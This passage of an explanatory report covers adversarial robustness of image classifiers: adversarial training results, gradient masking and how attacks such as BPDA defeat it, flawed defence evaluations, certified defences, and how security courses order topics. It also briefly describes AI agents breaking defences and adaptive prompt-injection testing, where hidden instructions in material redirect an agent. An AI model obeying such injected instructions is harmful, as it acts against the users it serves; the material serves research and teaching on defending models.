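PGD finds those other changes, and the network's accuracy falls to zero. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, in which the network resists the single-step attack it trained on but fails completely against a multi-step attack. Testing with FGSM from a random starting point doesn't reveal the problem, since the network still scored 95.0%. An attacker doesn't need the network's own gradients either, because PGD examples made on an independently trained copy also reduced the original network's accuracy to 0.0%.

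Whether training on FGSM examples fails depends on the perturbation budget, ε. When ε is small, FGSM and PGD find much the same examples, so this training works reasonably well.

### Can single-step training be repaired?

Researchers have a strong incentive to make single-step training work, because it needs two gradient computations per update, whereas training against ten-step PGD needs eleven. One fix, N-FGSM, adds random noise to the image before the attack step, so that the network doesn't train against a single predictable change. Another, N-AAER, also penalises the network when the attack step lowers the loss instead of raising it, which is a sign that the network's gradients have become misleading.

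*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares both with PGD training on CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The figures are robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks:

| Training | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 | ε = 16/255 | ε = 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM, one step | 22.68% | 14.57% | 10.30% | 0.00% |
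| N-AAER, one step | 22.93% | 14.73% | 10.35% | 3.46% |
| PGD, ten steps | 23.78% | 15.61% | 10.93% | 4.13% |

At the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, the noise provides nearly all the benefit of PGD training with a fraction of the computation. At 32/255, the noise fails completely, but the extra penalty prevents the collapse. Even so, none of the three networks is much use at that budget.

### Training against PGD

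The last row of the CIFAR-10 comparison was the important result of 2017. A network trained on PGD examples kept 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, although it had only ever trained against seven. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the results were much better:

| Attack on the PGD-trained MNIST network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |

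The same MNIST network with ordinary training scored 99.2% on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM.

MNIST may be an unusually easy case. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their trained network used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters act as thresholds, ignoring every pixel value below a certain level. Since MNIST pixels are nearly all close to black or white, a threshold removes most of what an attacker can add and loses little of the digit. No similar trick works for colour photographs. Even on MNIST, thresholds aren't enough on their own. When Mądry and colleagues built similar features into a network by hand, PGD fooled it on every test image. The trained network's accuracy also drops sharply once ε exceeds 0.3, the budget used in training.

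Larger networks helped. After PGD training on MNIST, a network that was too small gave every image the same label, although ordinary training of the same network succeeded. Mądry and colleagues explain that the boundary between two classes has to be more complicated because it must go around a whole box for each image, not just a point. On CIFAR-10, a network with layers a tenth as wide scored 79.4% on clean images and 43.7% under 20 steps of PGD, so the extra width improved clean accuracy by 8 points and robust accuracy by only 2.

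A weak attack can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Testing the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by 10 points, giving 56% instead of 46%. Transferred attacks were weaker still. PGD examples made on an independently trained copy left accuracy at 64.2%, and those made on an ordinary network left it at 86.0%, barely below the accuracy on clean images.

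Mądry and colleagues also point out that an earlier paper, which tested its defence only with FGSM, reported an impossible 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. With any budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label. The FGSM test must have missed changes that a stronger attack would have found.

Their result has held up well. On RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, a leaderboard whose early edition dates from about the end of 2020, a CIFAR-10 network trained by their method has 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than two percentage points below the original figure.

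### The record since then

The model list by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, shows how far the method has come on CIFAR-10 at the same budget of 8/255:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best in 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
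| Best in 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that the leaderboard's newest entries in July 2026 were from 2024. The best score rose by about 22 points between 2018 and 2020 but by only 8 in the next four years.

Much of the improvement came from more data and larger networks. Developers trained one design on the list in 2020 both with and without extra images, and the extra images raised its robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. According to an older copy of the leaderboard, preserved in *Initial Query*, a test log on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, the two leading networks of 2023 trained on an additional 50 million synthetic images. That is a thousand times the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 itself.

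Increasing a network's size brings smaller gains. Three networks from 2021, all trained with the same kind of generated images, reached 58.50%, 63.38% and 66.10% in order of size. The largest has roughly seven times as many weights as the middle one but scored less than 3 points higher. The leading network of 2024 is larger still. Reaching the top of the list this way also requires running the attack steps on every generated image.

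Training with less compute gives much lower robust accuracy, but it still matches the older results. Two small networks from 2020, trained with single-step attacks, have robust accuracies of 43.21% and 43.93%, about the same as the much larger network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues.

On ImageNet, the usual budget is only 4/255. The best network on the list reaches 78.62% clean accuracy and 59.68% robust accuracy, compared with 62.56% and 29.22% for a ResNet-50 from 2019. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, the best robust accuracy is 42.66%. Even the best networks still fail on a quarter to more than half of the test images when attacked with changes that people barely notice.

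These scores are upper bounds, and they can differ between sources. Bunzel gives 75.28% for the network he considers the most robust on CIFAR-10, but Croce and colleagues list the same network at 73.10%, in second place, probably because he uses the AutoAttack score while they aim to report the lowest accuracy any attack has produced. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) presents a newer attack that succeeded more often than AutoAttack in 54 of 60 comparisons on CIFAR-10, so other scores may fall too.

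Resistance to small pixel changes also doesn't carry over to every other kind of image change. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network scored 74.4%, while three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is a bad case for adversarially trained networks, but adversarial training does help when results are averaged over many kinds of image damage.

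### What does robustness cost in accuracy?

Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on clean images. Papers on robust training rarely say how many more, because they mostly compare their networks with other robust ones. Bunzel set 184 networks from RobustBench against ordinary networks of the same or a similar design:

| Images and budget | Average change in clean accuracy (percentage points) |
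|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | −7.6 |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | −8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | −17.5 |

Ordinary networks typically score about 96% on CIFAR-10, so the 7.6-point loss from training against L∞ attacks nearly triples the number of errors. A company that expects few attacks could easily lose more from the extra errors than it gains in security.

The comparison is rough because Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary version of about half of the networks and used a related design instead. If only exact matches are counted, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points, while the CIFAR-10 gap under L∞ hardly changes. The averages also include many older networks. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks under L∞ average 93.65% on clean images, about two points below ordinary networks of the most common designs.

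Researchers disagree about whether a robust classifier must be less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues to support the view that it must. An invented example shows how this could happen. Each image has one strong feature, with a value of 1 or −1, that matches the label 95% of the time. It also has 10,000 faint features, each shifted by 0.03 towards the correct label but obscured by independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the faint features has the same shift but a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can reverse the shift, which reduces the average's accuracy to 0.1%, but the change is too small to reverse the strong feature. The most accurate classifier on unaltered images therefore relies on the faint features, while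 a robust one has to ignore them and has an error rate of 5%.

This matches Ilyas and colleagues' finding that non-robust features help to label clean images. The example proves that robustness and accuracy can conflict, but it assumes that no robust feature is right more than 95% of the time. Experiments would have to show whether this holds for photographs, and one reason to doubt it is that people can usually label both the clean and the altered picture. Bunzel also cites researchers who argue that a better definition of robustness could reconcile it with accuracy, or that better training could reduce the conflict.

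The RobustBench list gives some support to the view that a classifier can be made robust without losing much clean accuracy. A WideResNet-28-10 from 2019 has a clean accuracy of 89.69% and a robust accuracy of 59.53%, while one from 2023 has 92.44% and 67.31%. The gap in clean accuracy from the ordinary WideResNet, which scores 94.78%, fell from 5.1 points to 2.3. So a good part of the accuracy lost in earlier networks was due to how people trained them. Some networks avoid the loss by combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one. The best of these on clean images scores 95.23%, slightly above the ordinary WideResNet, and still has a robust accuracy of 68.06%.

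These comparisons favour the robust networks, however, because many of them trained on extra images and the ordinary network didn't. An ordinary network with the same extra data might also be more accurate, which would widen the gap. In Bunzel's comparison on CIFAR-100, the most robust network is about 20 points less accurate than an ordinary network of a related design, which suggests that the loss of accuracy remains large when there are many classes.

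## When does a failed attack say nothing about safety?

A robust accuracy of 60% means that a particular attack failed on 60% of the images. Some of those images may have no adversarial example within the budget, but on others the attack may have missed one because of a bug in its code or because the defence made the gradients useless. The figure is the same either way, so anyone who tests a classifier also has to test the attack.

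### Mistakes in the code

Most beginners' mistakes produce no error message. The program runs and prints a plausible accuracy.

| Mistake | What goes wrong | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pixel scale | A budget of 8/255 moves pixels on the 0–255 scale by about 1/32 of a brightness level | Accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy, however many steps the attack takes |
| ε applied after normalisation | The true budget is several times smaller than the stated one | Accuracy falls too slowly as ε grows |
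| Model left in training mode | Some layers behave differently in training and in use | Clean accuracy is too low, or changes from run to run |
| Gradients accumulated between steps | Old gradients outweigh the current one | PGD needs far more steps than it should |
| Too few steps | The attack stops while the loss is still rising | Accuracy drops again when the number of steps doubles |
| Already misclassified images counted as successes | The attack gets credit for the model's own errors | The success rate is above zero at ε = 0 |

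If the model is left in training mode, the attacker computes gradients for a slightly different network from the one people will use, because some layers behave differently in that mode. Dropout switches off random units, and batch normalisation rescales each image using the other images in the batch.

Accumulated gradients are a peculiarity of PyTorch, which adds each new gradient to the stored one until the program clears it. In the two-pixel example, PGD reached the maximum loss of 1.8 in six steps. If the program never clears the gradient, the attack reverses direction on the second pixel one step late, and the loss after six steps is only 1.4.

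Unlike the other mistakes, counting the classifier's errors on clean images as successes makes the attack look stronger. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classifies 87.3% of clean images correctly, so an attack that leaves every image unchanged would have a 12.7% success rate by this count.

Three quick checks catch most of these mistakes. First, with ε = 0, accuracy should equal the model's published clean accuracy. A program that wrongly clips normalised MNIST pixels to the range 0 to 1 often fails this check, because the clipping turns black into dark grey and white into medium grey. Second, the largest pixel change, measured on the 0–1 scale, should be close to ε and never above it. Third, PGD should reduce an undefended network's accuracy to nearly zero at the usual ε.

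### How rounding can hide an adversarial example

A correctly coded attack can still fail because of gradient masking, where the model's gradients are useless to an attacker but adversarial examples still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) identify three forms that defences commonly cause. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, random gradients change each time the model runs, and vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses the same classification.

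The four-pixel classifier, with every pixel at 0.5 and a score of 1.0, shows how gradients shatter. Suppose a defence first rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth. The image and its score stay the same, but raising a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51 no longer changes the score, because the rounded value is still 0.5. The slope of the rounding step is therefore zero. Backpropagation multiplies the first pixel's old slope of −0.54 by this zero, and the other three slopes become zero in the same way. FGSM takes the sign of zero and changes nothing, and PGD never leaves its starting point.

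The adversarial example that FGSM found earlier, (0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.7), still works. Its values are already tenths, so rounding doesn't change them and the score is still −0.6. To find it, an attacker can compute the gradient as if there were no rounding, then try the result on the complete classifier. Rounding gives some protection, since it raises the smallest successful budget from 0.125 to just over 0.15, but a test with FGSM would make the classifier look safe at any budget.

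Athalye and colleagues call the general version of this trick backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth substitute when computing gradients. If the step returns nearly the same image, as rounding and noise removal do, the attacker can usually compute gradients as if the step did nothing. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations.

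### Random and vanishing gradients

Some defences resize the image at random or switch off random units in the network, so a gradient computed for one random version may not help against the next. The attacker can average the gradients over many versions, a method called expectation over transformation. One defence switches off units at random, and its developers had tested it only with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero by averaging ten gradients at each of many steps and fixing a numerical instability.

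Gradients vanish or explode in defences that process the image repeatedly in a loop before classifying it. If each of 50 rounds halves the gradient, less than a million-billionth of it remains, and rounding errors may determine its sign. If each round multiplies it by 1.5, it grows by a factor of more than 600 million. The attacker can use BPDA to skip the loop when computing the gradient. The attacker can also describe the image by different variables, chosen so that the loop leaves every image they produce unchanged, and search over those variables.

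### How Carlini and Wagner defeated defensive distillation

An early defence called defensive distillation masked gradients through the softmax. Its developers trained one network, then trained a second on the first network's probabilities. They divided the logits by a constant called the temperature during training, but not when the network was in use. With a temperature of 100, the logits reaching the softmax were about 100 times larger in use than in training.

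For example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 for "stop", "speed limit" and "yield" become 400, 200 and 100. The probability of "stop" then differs from 1 by about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for 32-bit numbers to record. The program computes both the loss and the gradient as exactly zero, so FGSM has no direction in which to change the image.

Carlini and Wagner's attack, published in 2017, avoids the problem by working with the logits directly. To get a chosen wrong label t, it minimises

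‖δ‖₂² + c · max(largest other logit − logit of t, 0).

As in the search used by Szegedy and colleagues, one term keeps the change small, and c sets the balance between the two terms. In the road-sign example, the score for "speed limit" is 200 below the score for "stop", and the attacker can follow the slope of that gap however extreme the probabilities are. Once the target label is ahead, the second term is zero, leaving only the size of the change to minimize.

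The attack worked on distilled networks as well as on ordinary ones. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of how researchers test robustness, treats this result as the start of an arms race between attacks and defences. PGD can use the same idea by increasing the gap between two logits instead of the cross-entropy loss.

### Seven of nine defences

Athalye and colleagues investigated how common masking was among new defences. They took nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed robustness against white-box attackers without offering a proof. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. Attacks designed for these defences, within the threat model each paper had chosen, defeated six completely and one partly. The table gives four of the six:

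| Defence | Type of masking | Accuracy its developers reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros (CIFAR-10) | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the image from clean patches and similar methods (ImageNet) | Shattered and random | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Random | 32.8% | 0% |
| Moving the image towards more typical images (CIFAR-10) | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

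The developers of the resizing defence had dismissed a stronger attack, one that accounts for many random choices at once, as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack, and it succeeded even when they counted an image as a success only if the network got it wrong ten times out of ten.

The defence that was only partly broken replaces each MNIST digit with a similar one from an image generator, and it kept 55% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues argue that much of this accuracy is accidental. They found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real version searches imperfectly for the closest image, so it sometimes alters these examples enough to make the attack fail.

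The two defences that didn't rely on masking both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' method kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which supports their original claim. Combining it with a masking defence, the ones-and-zeros encoding, lowered accuracy under the new attack to 30%, though the developers had reported 80%. The combined network had trained against a weak attack and learned to resist only that attack.

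Seven out of nine is a large share, but it comes from one conference in one year. Athalye and colleagues also left out two defences with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness.

### Warning signs

Masking often produces results that should be impossible if the attack were working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- One-step attacks beat iterative ones. An attacker who can take many steps should do at least as well as one who takes a single step, so the iterative attack is probably stuck.
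- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones. A white-box attacker can always ignore the gradients and use a black-box method. The encoding defence with a reported accuracy of 80% scored only 67% on examples transferred from another network.
- An unlimited budget doesn't give 100% success, although it allows the attacker to make every image uniformly grey.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points.
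- A much larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

These signs show that the attack is failing, but not why. For example, Kurakin and colleagues' one-step attack on Inception v3 did no better with a larger perturbation budget, even though the network had no defence.

A result without warning signs doesn't prove that the attack is good, and Athalye and colleagues caution that their list of signs may not cover every case. For example, someone who runs only FGSM on a network with catastrophic overfitting sees high accuracy and has no result from another attack to compare it with.

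### What AutoAttack combines

AutoAttack makes the comparison routine by running four attacks with fixed settings. The first two are versions of Auto-PGD:

- APGD-CE raises the ordinary cross-entropy loss.
- APGD-DLR uses the true label's lead over the best other logit, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 4, 2 and 1 this ratio is 2/3, and it is still 2/3 when they are 400, 200 and 100, so the scaling that protected distilled networks has no effect.
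- FAB looks for the smallest change that reaches the boundary with another label.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help.

An image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all four attacks, because different attacks can succeed on different images. If two attacks each succeed on 40% of the images, with no overlap, testing with either one alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but the true figure is at most 20%.

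According to Talluri, the developers of AutoAttack retested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. However, researchers don't always run the full set of attacks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, which it considers much less effective than the others, and uses only a quarter of the test images. Its figures are about half a point higher than those on RobustBench, so small differences between papers may come from differences in how the models were tested.

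### Why a fixed set of attacks isn't enough

The developer of a new defence can run AutoAttack in advance and adjust the design until the defence passes. An adaptive attacker studies the finished defence and then designs an attack against its weakest part, perhaps by replacing a rounding step, averaging over randomness or choosing a different loss.

In a recent example Talluri describes, defences that clean each image with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, appeared robust because testers had used incorrect gradients and too few random runs. The protection collapsed when other researchers corrected both errors. Talluri also cites an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models by handling separately the parts of the loss that can mask each other.

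Adaptive attacks take expert work to design, and their results are hard to compare because each defence faces a different one. Testers therefore have good reason to use AutoAttack for comparison and also design their own attack before they believe a high score.

### A defence that failed after a one-character change

In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini showed how badly a published test can go wrong. The defence in his example had recently appeared at IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, and classified 92% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. When Carlini ran the developers' own attack on a subset of the images, accuracy rose to 100%. He then reversed the direction of each step of the attack by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

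The talk doesn't name the defence, but the details closely match those in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024). It concerns Sabre, which filters noise out of an image before classifying it. Carlini broke four versions, and each hid its adversarial examples in a different way:

1. The test code used BPDA although the filter already had useful gradients, and so replaced good gradients with poor ones. Without BPDA, accuracy on MNIST fell below 5%. Raising the number of PGD steps from 7 to 100 reduced it to zero.
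2. The developers added a rounding step with a supposedly smooth slope. A bug made the slope negative almost everywhere, so the attack moved away from adversarial examples.
3. A new version rounded values to eight levels, which made the gradient exactly zero. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 appeared to be 90%. Carlini skipped the rounding while computing the attack and restored it for the final test, and accuracy was zero.
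4. The last version had no rounding, but PGD raised its accuracy to 100%. Adding a minus sign to the step size reduced it to 4%.

The original paper already contained warning signs. It reported about 93% accuracy at ε = 0.5, where an attacker can make every image grey. On a set of speech recordings, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD.

Sabre's developers replied that the filter also removes natural noise and filters more strongly when it detects more noise. That could explain a modest rise in accuracy, but not why steps in the opposite direction fooled the classifier on nearly every image. They had also run AutoAttack and taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each input. They considered attacks designed specifically against Sabre outside the paper's scope. Carlini objects that a published defence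 will face such attacks, and that AutoAttack's developers describe it as a complement to adaptive attacks.

### Can AI agents find the flaws?

Checking defences by hand takes time, so researchers have begun to test whether AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code, can do it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a Google self-study course. An attack counted as successful if it reduced the classifier's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on unaltered images.

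The agents had to run each defence, make it differentiable, try FGSM and then extend FGSM to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, completed the first step for 31 of the 51 research defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Most failures came before the first attack, often because the code was complicated. When FGSM worked but masked gradients made PGD ineffective, the agent never found a way around the masking.

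The final version of the study, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), reports higher scores:

| Agent | Course exercises broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The first two agents did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many research defences. Exercise scores are therefore a poor predictor of performance on research code. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't measure what current agents could do.

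*AutoDojo* (2026) applies adaptive testing to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, five defences kept the success rate of a fixed attack close to zero. When the benchmark adapted its attacks to each defence, the attacks regained some success against four of the five.

### What a certificate adds

A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget can alter a particular image's label. For the four-pixel classifier without rounding, the lowest score an attacker can reach is 1.0 − 8ε. At ε = 0.1 this is 0.2, so no attack within that budget can change the label. FGSM's failure against the rounded version at ε = 0.2 was not evidence of safety, because an adversarial example existed within the budget.

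The share of images that are correctly classified and have a certificate is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The exact solver of Tjeng and colleagues made the two bounds equal for small MNIST networks, but it takes too much computation for large ones.

Randomised smoothing, which Talluri credits to Cohen and colleagues, needs less computation for larger networks. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the label that the network assigns most often. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the network assigns the winning label with probability p above one half, no change with an L2 norm below σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified distance is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. In practice the tester estimates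 p from a sample, so the certificate has a small, known chance of being wrong.

A certificate applies only to the stated norm and budget, so a proof for L2 changes of up to 0.58 doesn't rule out attacks that use a sticker or a rotation. An image without a certificate may still be safe, because many methods use cautious estimates. The proof also depends on the program that produces it being correct, and Talluri cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established verification programs.

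## In what order do AI security courses teach attacks, and what reasons do they give?

Courses that cover both evasion and data poisoning usually teach evasion first, though a few courses teach poisoning, privacy attacks or prompt injection before evasion. FGSM and PGD are often the first evasion attacks students learn, but some teachers start with a different one. Teachers who publish their syllabus rarely explain its order.

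### Evasion first, poisoning soon after

The clearest example is Chaganti's autumn 2026 seminar at Swarthmore College. The first class covered threat models and a taxonomy of attacks. A week later, on 8 September, the class discussed the papers that introduced FGSM and PGD, and the next day's lab covered attacks at inference time, when the model is in use. Poisoning and backdoors followed on 15 September, with *BadNets* among the readings, and also had their own lab. Jailbreaks and prompt injection, the best-known attacks on language models, are not scheduled until 24 November.

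Oprea (2025) also taught evasion before poisoning, three days earlier, in *AI Security and Privacy* at Northeastern University. But the required reading on evasion was the 2017 paper by Carlini and Wagner, whose attack defeated defensive distillation. That attack also uses the input gradient, but students could do the reading without working through FGSM or PGD.

The course at the University of Cagliari has a similar order. Biggio (2025), in *Machine Learning Security*, goes from threat modelling to evasion, then to a guest lecture on certified defences, and only then to poisoning. This is not the historical order of Biggio's own work. The reading list that Biggio (2024) gave the previous year's students includes his poisoning attack of 2012 as well as his evasion attack of 2013. Six of its eleven papers are about evasion and defences against it, and neither the FGSM paper nor the PGD paper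 is among them. (The lectures may still cover both methods.)

In their 2018 lecture at MIT, Mądry and colleagues list the threats in the order a developer would face them: poisoning during training, adversarial examples at inference, and model stealing and privacy attacks after deployment. They then skip poisoning and start with adversarial examples, teaching FGSM and PGD together.

Two programmes outside the usual university timetable also start with attacks on image models. The XLab AI Security Guide, a free set of readings and coding exercises from the University of Chicago, begins its technical part with FGSM and PGD, followed by the Carlini–Wagner attack and black-box attacks. The next two parts cover jailbreaking language models and tampering with models whose weights are public. None of the main parts covers data poisoning, so the guide is evidence that courses teach FGSM first, but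 not that they teach it before poisoning. The AI Security Bootcamp, a seven-day programme in Singapore in April 2026, scheduled attacks on image models and then backdoors on the same day.

A seminar at George Mason University (2026) is the clearest exception. The table lists it with the other courses, along with *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a graduate seminar with the same name as the textbook on gradient masking.

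| Course | Term | Before the first attack | First attack, with reading or lab | Poisoning and backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT 6.883 | Spring 2018 | Ten lectures of a deep learning course | FGSM and PGD | In later lectures |
| Northeastern CY 4100 | Autumn 2025 | Reviews of deep learning and language models, taxonomy of attacks | Evasion; Carlini and Wagner | Three days later |
| Cagliari, Machine Learning Security | 2025/26 | Threat modelling | Evasion | After evasion and certified defences |
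| George Mason seminar | Spring 2026 | Differential privacy | Membership inference | Poisoning a week before evasion, backdoors five weeks after it |
| IST 597, Trustworthy Machine Learning | Spring 2026 | Overview, machine learning basics, generative models | Evasion; the FGSM paper, Carlini and Wagner, and others | Backdoors after a session on defences, other poisoning later |
| AI Security Bootcamp, Singapore | April 2026 | A day of threat modelling | Attacks on image models | Backdoors on the same day |
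| Swarthmore CS 91R | Autumn 2026 | Threat models, taxonomy of attacks | FGSM and PGD papers; lab on inference-time attacks | One week later |
| XLab guide | Self-paced | Setup and ethics | FGSM, with coding exercises | Not a main topic |

The table shows that several institutions teach evasion before poisoning, but it can't be used to estimate what percentage of AI security courses do so. It includes only courses with public web pages, so it leaves out those behind a university login. It also probably over-represents exceptions, because some of the searches were specifically for them. Syllabuses also show what teachers planned, which may differ from what they taught.

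### The first attack is rarely the first lesson

Many courses spend weeks on other topics before students attack anything. In the *Trustworthy Machine Learning* seminar, the first six sessions are an overview, four classes on machine learning basics and one on generative models. FGSM appears in the seventh session. The PGD paper appears in the eighth, under defences, so the course treats PGD as a way to train networks as well as an attack.

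CS 5434, an autumn 2025 course on trustworthy AI, began with AI pipelines and the threats to them, a survey of the field and several definitions. The slides for 8 September, *Adversarial Robustness* (2025), teach FGSM as the method for making adversarial examples, then cover adversarial training. The class on 10 September covered data poisoning.

*Evasion Attacks & Adversarial Examples*, Li's notes for a course on emerging systems security, places these attacks in week 3 and poisoning in week 4. The week 3 class lasts about two and a half hours, with 15 minutes on FGSM, 20 on PGD and 15 on the Carlini–Wagner attack. Most of the remaining time goes to threat models, transfer and attacks on physical objects.

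At the University of Idaho, the opening lecture by Vakanski (2024), *Introduction to Adversarial Machine Learning*, starts with random noise, moves through FGSM and PGD to stronger evasion attacks, then covers defences, poisoning and privacy.

A course can start with adversarial examples without starting with FGSM. At Columbia University, Jana (2026) covered adversarial inputs in the second class of *ML Security*. The assigned reading was the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, which used a slow search that FGSM was meant to replace. The next week's reading was OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. The listed readings don't include the FGSM or PGD papers.

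Most of these courses teach evasion before poisoning. Fewer teach FGSM or PGD as the first attack. Almost none begin with either method, because teachers nearly always cover threat models, a review of machine learning, or both first.

### Courses that start somewhere else

The George Mason seminar spent its first four meetings on privacy. It began with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person's data, and then covered membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training set. Poisoning came on 26 February and evasion on 5 March, when Carlini and Wagner's paper was required reading and the FGSM paper was only suggested. Backdoors came on 9 April, after jailbreaks, so the seminar did not simply reverse the usual order.

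In *AI Security Threats against Pervasive Robotic Systems*, Mittal and Chen (2023) also put poisoning first among attacks on models. Their proposed course at Mississippi State University follows information through a robot, from its sensors to its AI models to its motors. The part on models covers training attacks before inference attacks. Mittal and Chen argue that students must understand how a model learns and produces its outputs before they can defend it. In the first lab, students train a language model to interpret voice commands. In the second, they poison the same model with bad examples and see the robot's navigation get worse. The next module covers adversarial examples, along with model stealing and attempts to recover private training data.

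Even in this course, though, students meet a loose form of evasion before poisoning. Mittal and Chen introduce the subject with stickers that fool a road-sign classifier and glasses that fool face recognition. In the module on sensors, students design an obstacle with a transparent surface, or a fake picture of one, to deceive the robot's camera. They need no gradients for this, and they learn to calculate adversarial examples only later.

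Stanford's *AI security*, a lecture in a general computer security course, also uses a different order. It begins with an attack in which a small change to a single training image causes errors on many test images, followed by FGSM and then prompt injection. The recipe on the FGSM slide repeats the gradient step a few times, which makes it the basic iterative method without the clipping. The choice of first example probably matters less in a lecture that covers so much than in a course that spends a week on each attack.

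Some professional courses teach attacks on data first. Graduate School USA's *Securing AI/ML Systems* covers poisoning in its third module, alongside access control and dataset protection, before the module on adversarial machine learning. This order suits a course structured around what an organisation has to protect.

For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) wrote two capture-the-flag challenges rather than a full course. In these puzzles, students break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Both challenges involve poisoning training data, and in one, students influence the data that a chatbot learns from. Undergraduates and graduate students at Carnegie Mellon tried the challenges, so poisoning can at least serve as a hands-on introduction. Kakkad and colleagues didn't compare it with an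 introduction through evasion.

Other courses begin with language models and may never cover image classifiers. The security part of *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (2025) starts from a list of common weaknesses in language-model applications published by OWASP, a security organisation. Students carry out a prompt injection on a review site, get an AI agent to run commands on a database, and exploit agents that don't check their inputs or outputs. They finish with "document poisoning", another form of prompt injection, which doesn't change the model's training data. A spring 2026 seminar at the University of Southern California also opened with the adversarial risks of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots.

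Conventional security can come first too. Tirmazi and Tirmazi (2025), in *Hands-On Adversarial AI*, start with hash functions, which turn data of any length into short codes that programs use to store and find things. An attacker who finds many inputs with the same code can slow a program to a crawl. Neural networks come second, FGSM and PGD third. The introduction to the first part, *Classical Adversarial Thinking*, gives the purpose as learning to think like an adversary. Since the course expects no experience of machine learning, hash collisions let students attack something before they know what a gradient is. Tirmazi and Tirmazi tell those who already know machine learning to skip straight to the third part. (The *Instructor Manual* explains how to unlock the encrypted solutions, which is useful but no help on the question of order.)

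The first AI Security Bootcamp, held in London in August 2025, was for people who knew machine learning but were new to security. Its four-week plan began with security basics, then covered the protection of AI infrastructure, and then attacks on models. The Singapore edition was for security professionals with at least five years' experience, and it required no background in AI. Participants studied the fundamentals of machine learning beforehand, and the course reached attacks on image models on the second day. The two groups needed different preparation, which seems to explain much of the difference between the plans.

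### What reasons do teachers give?

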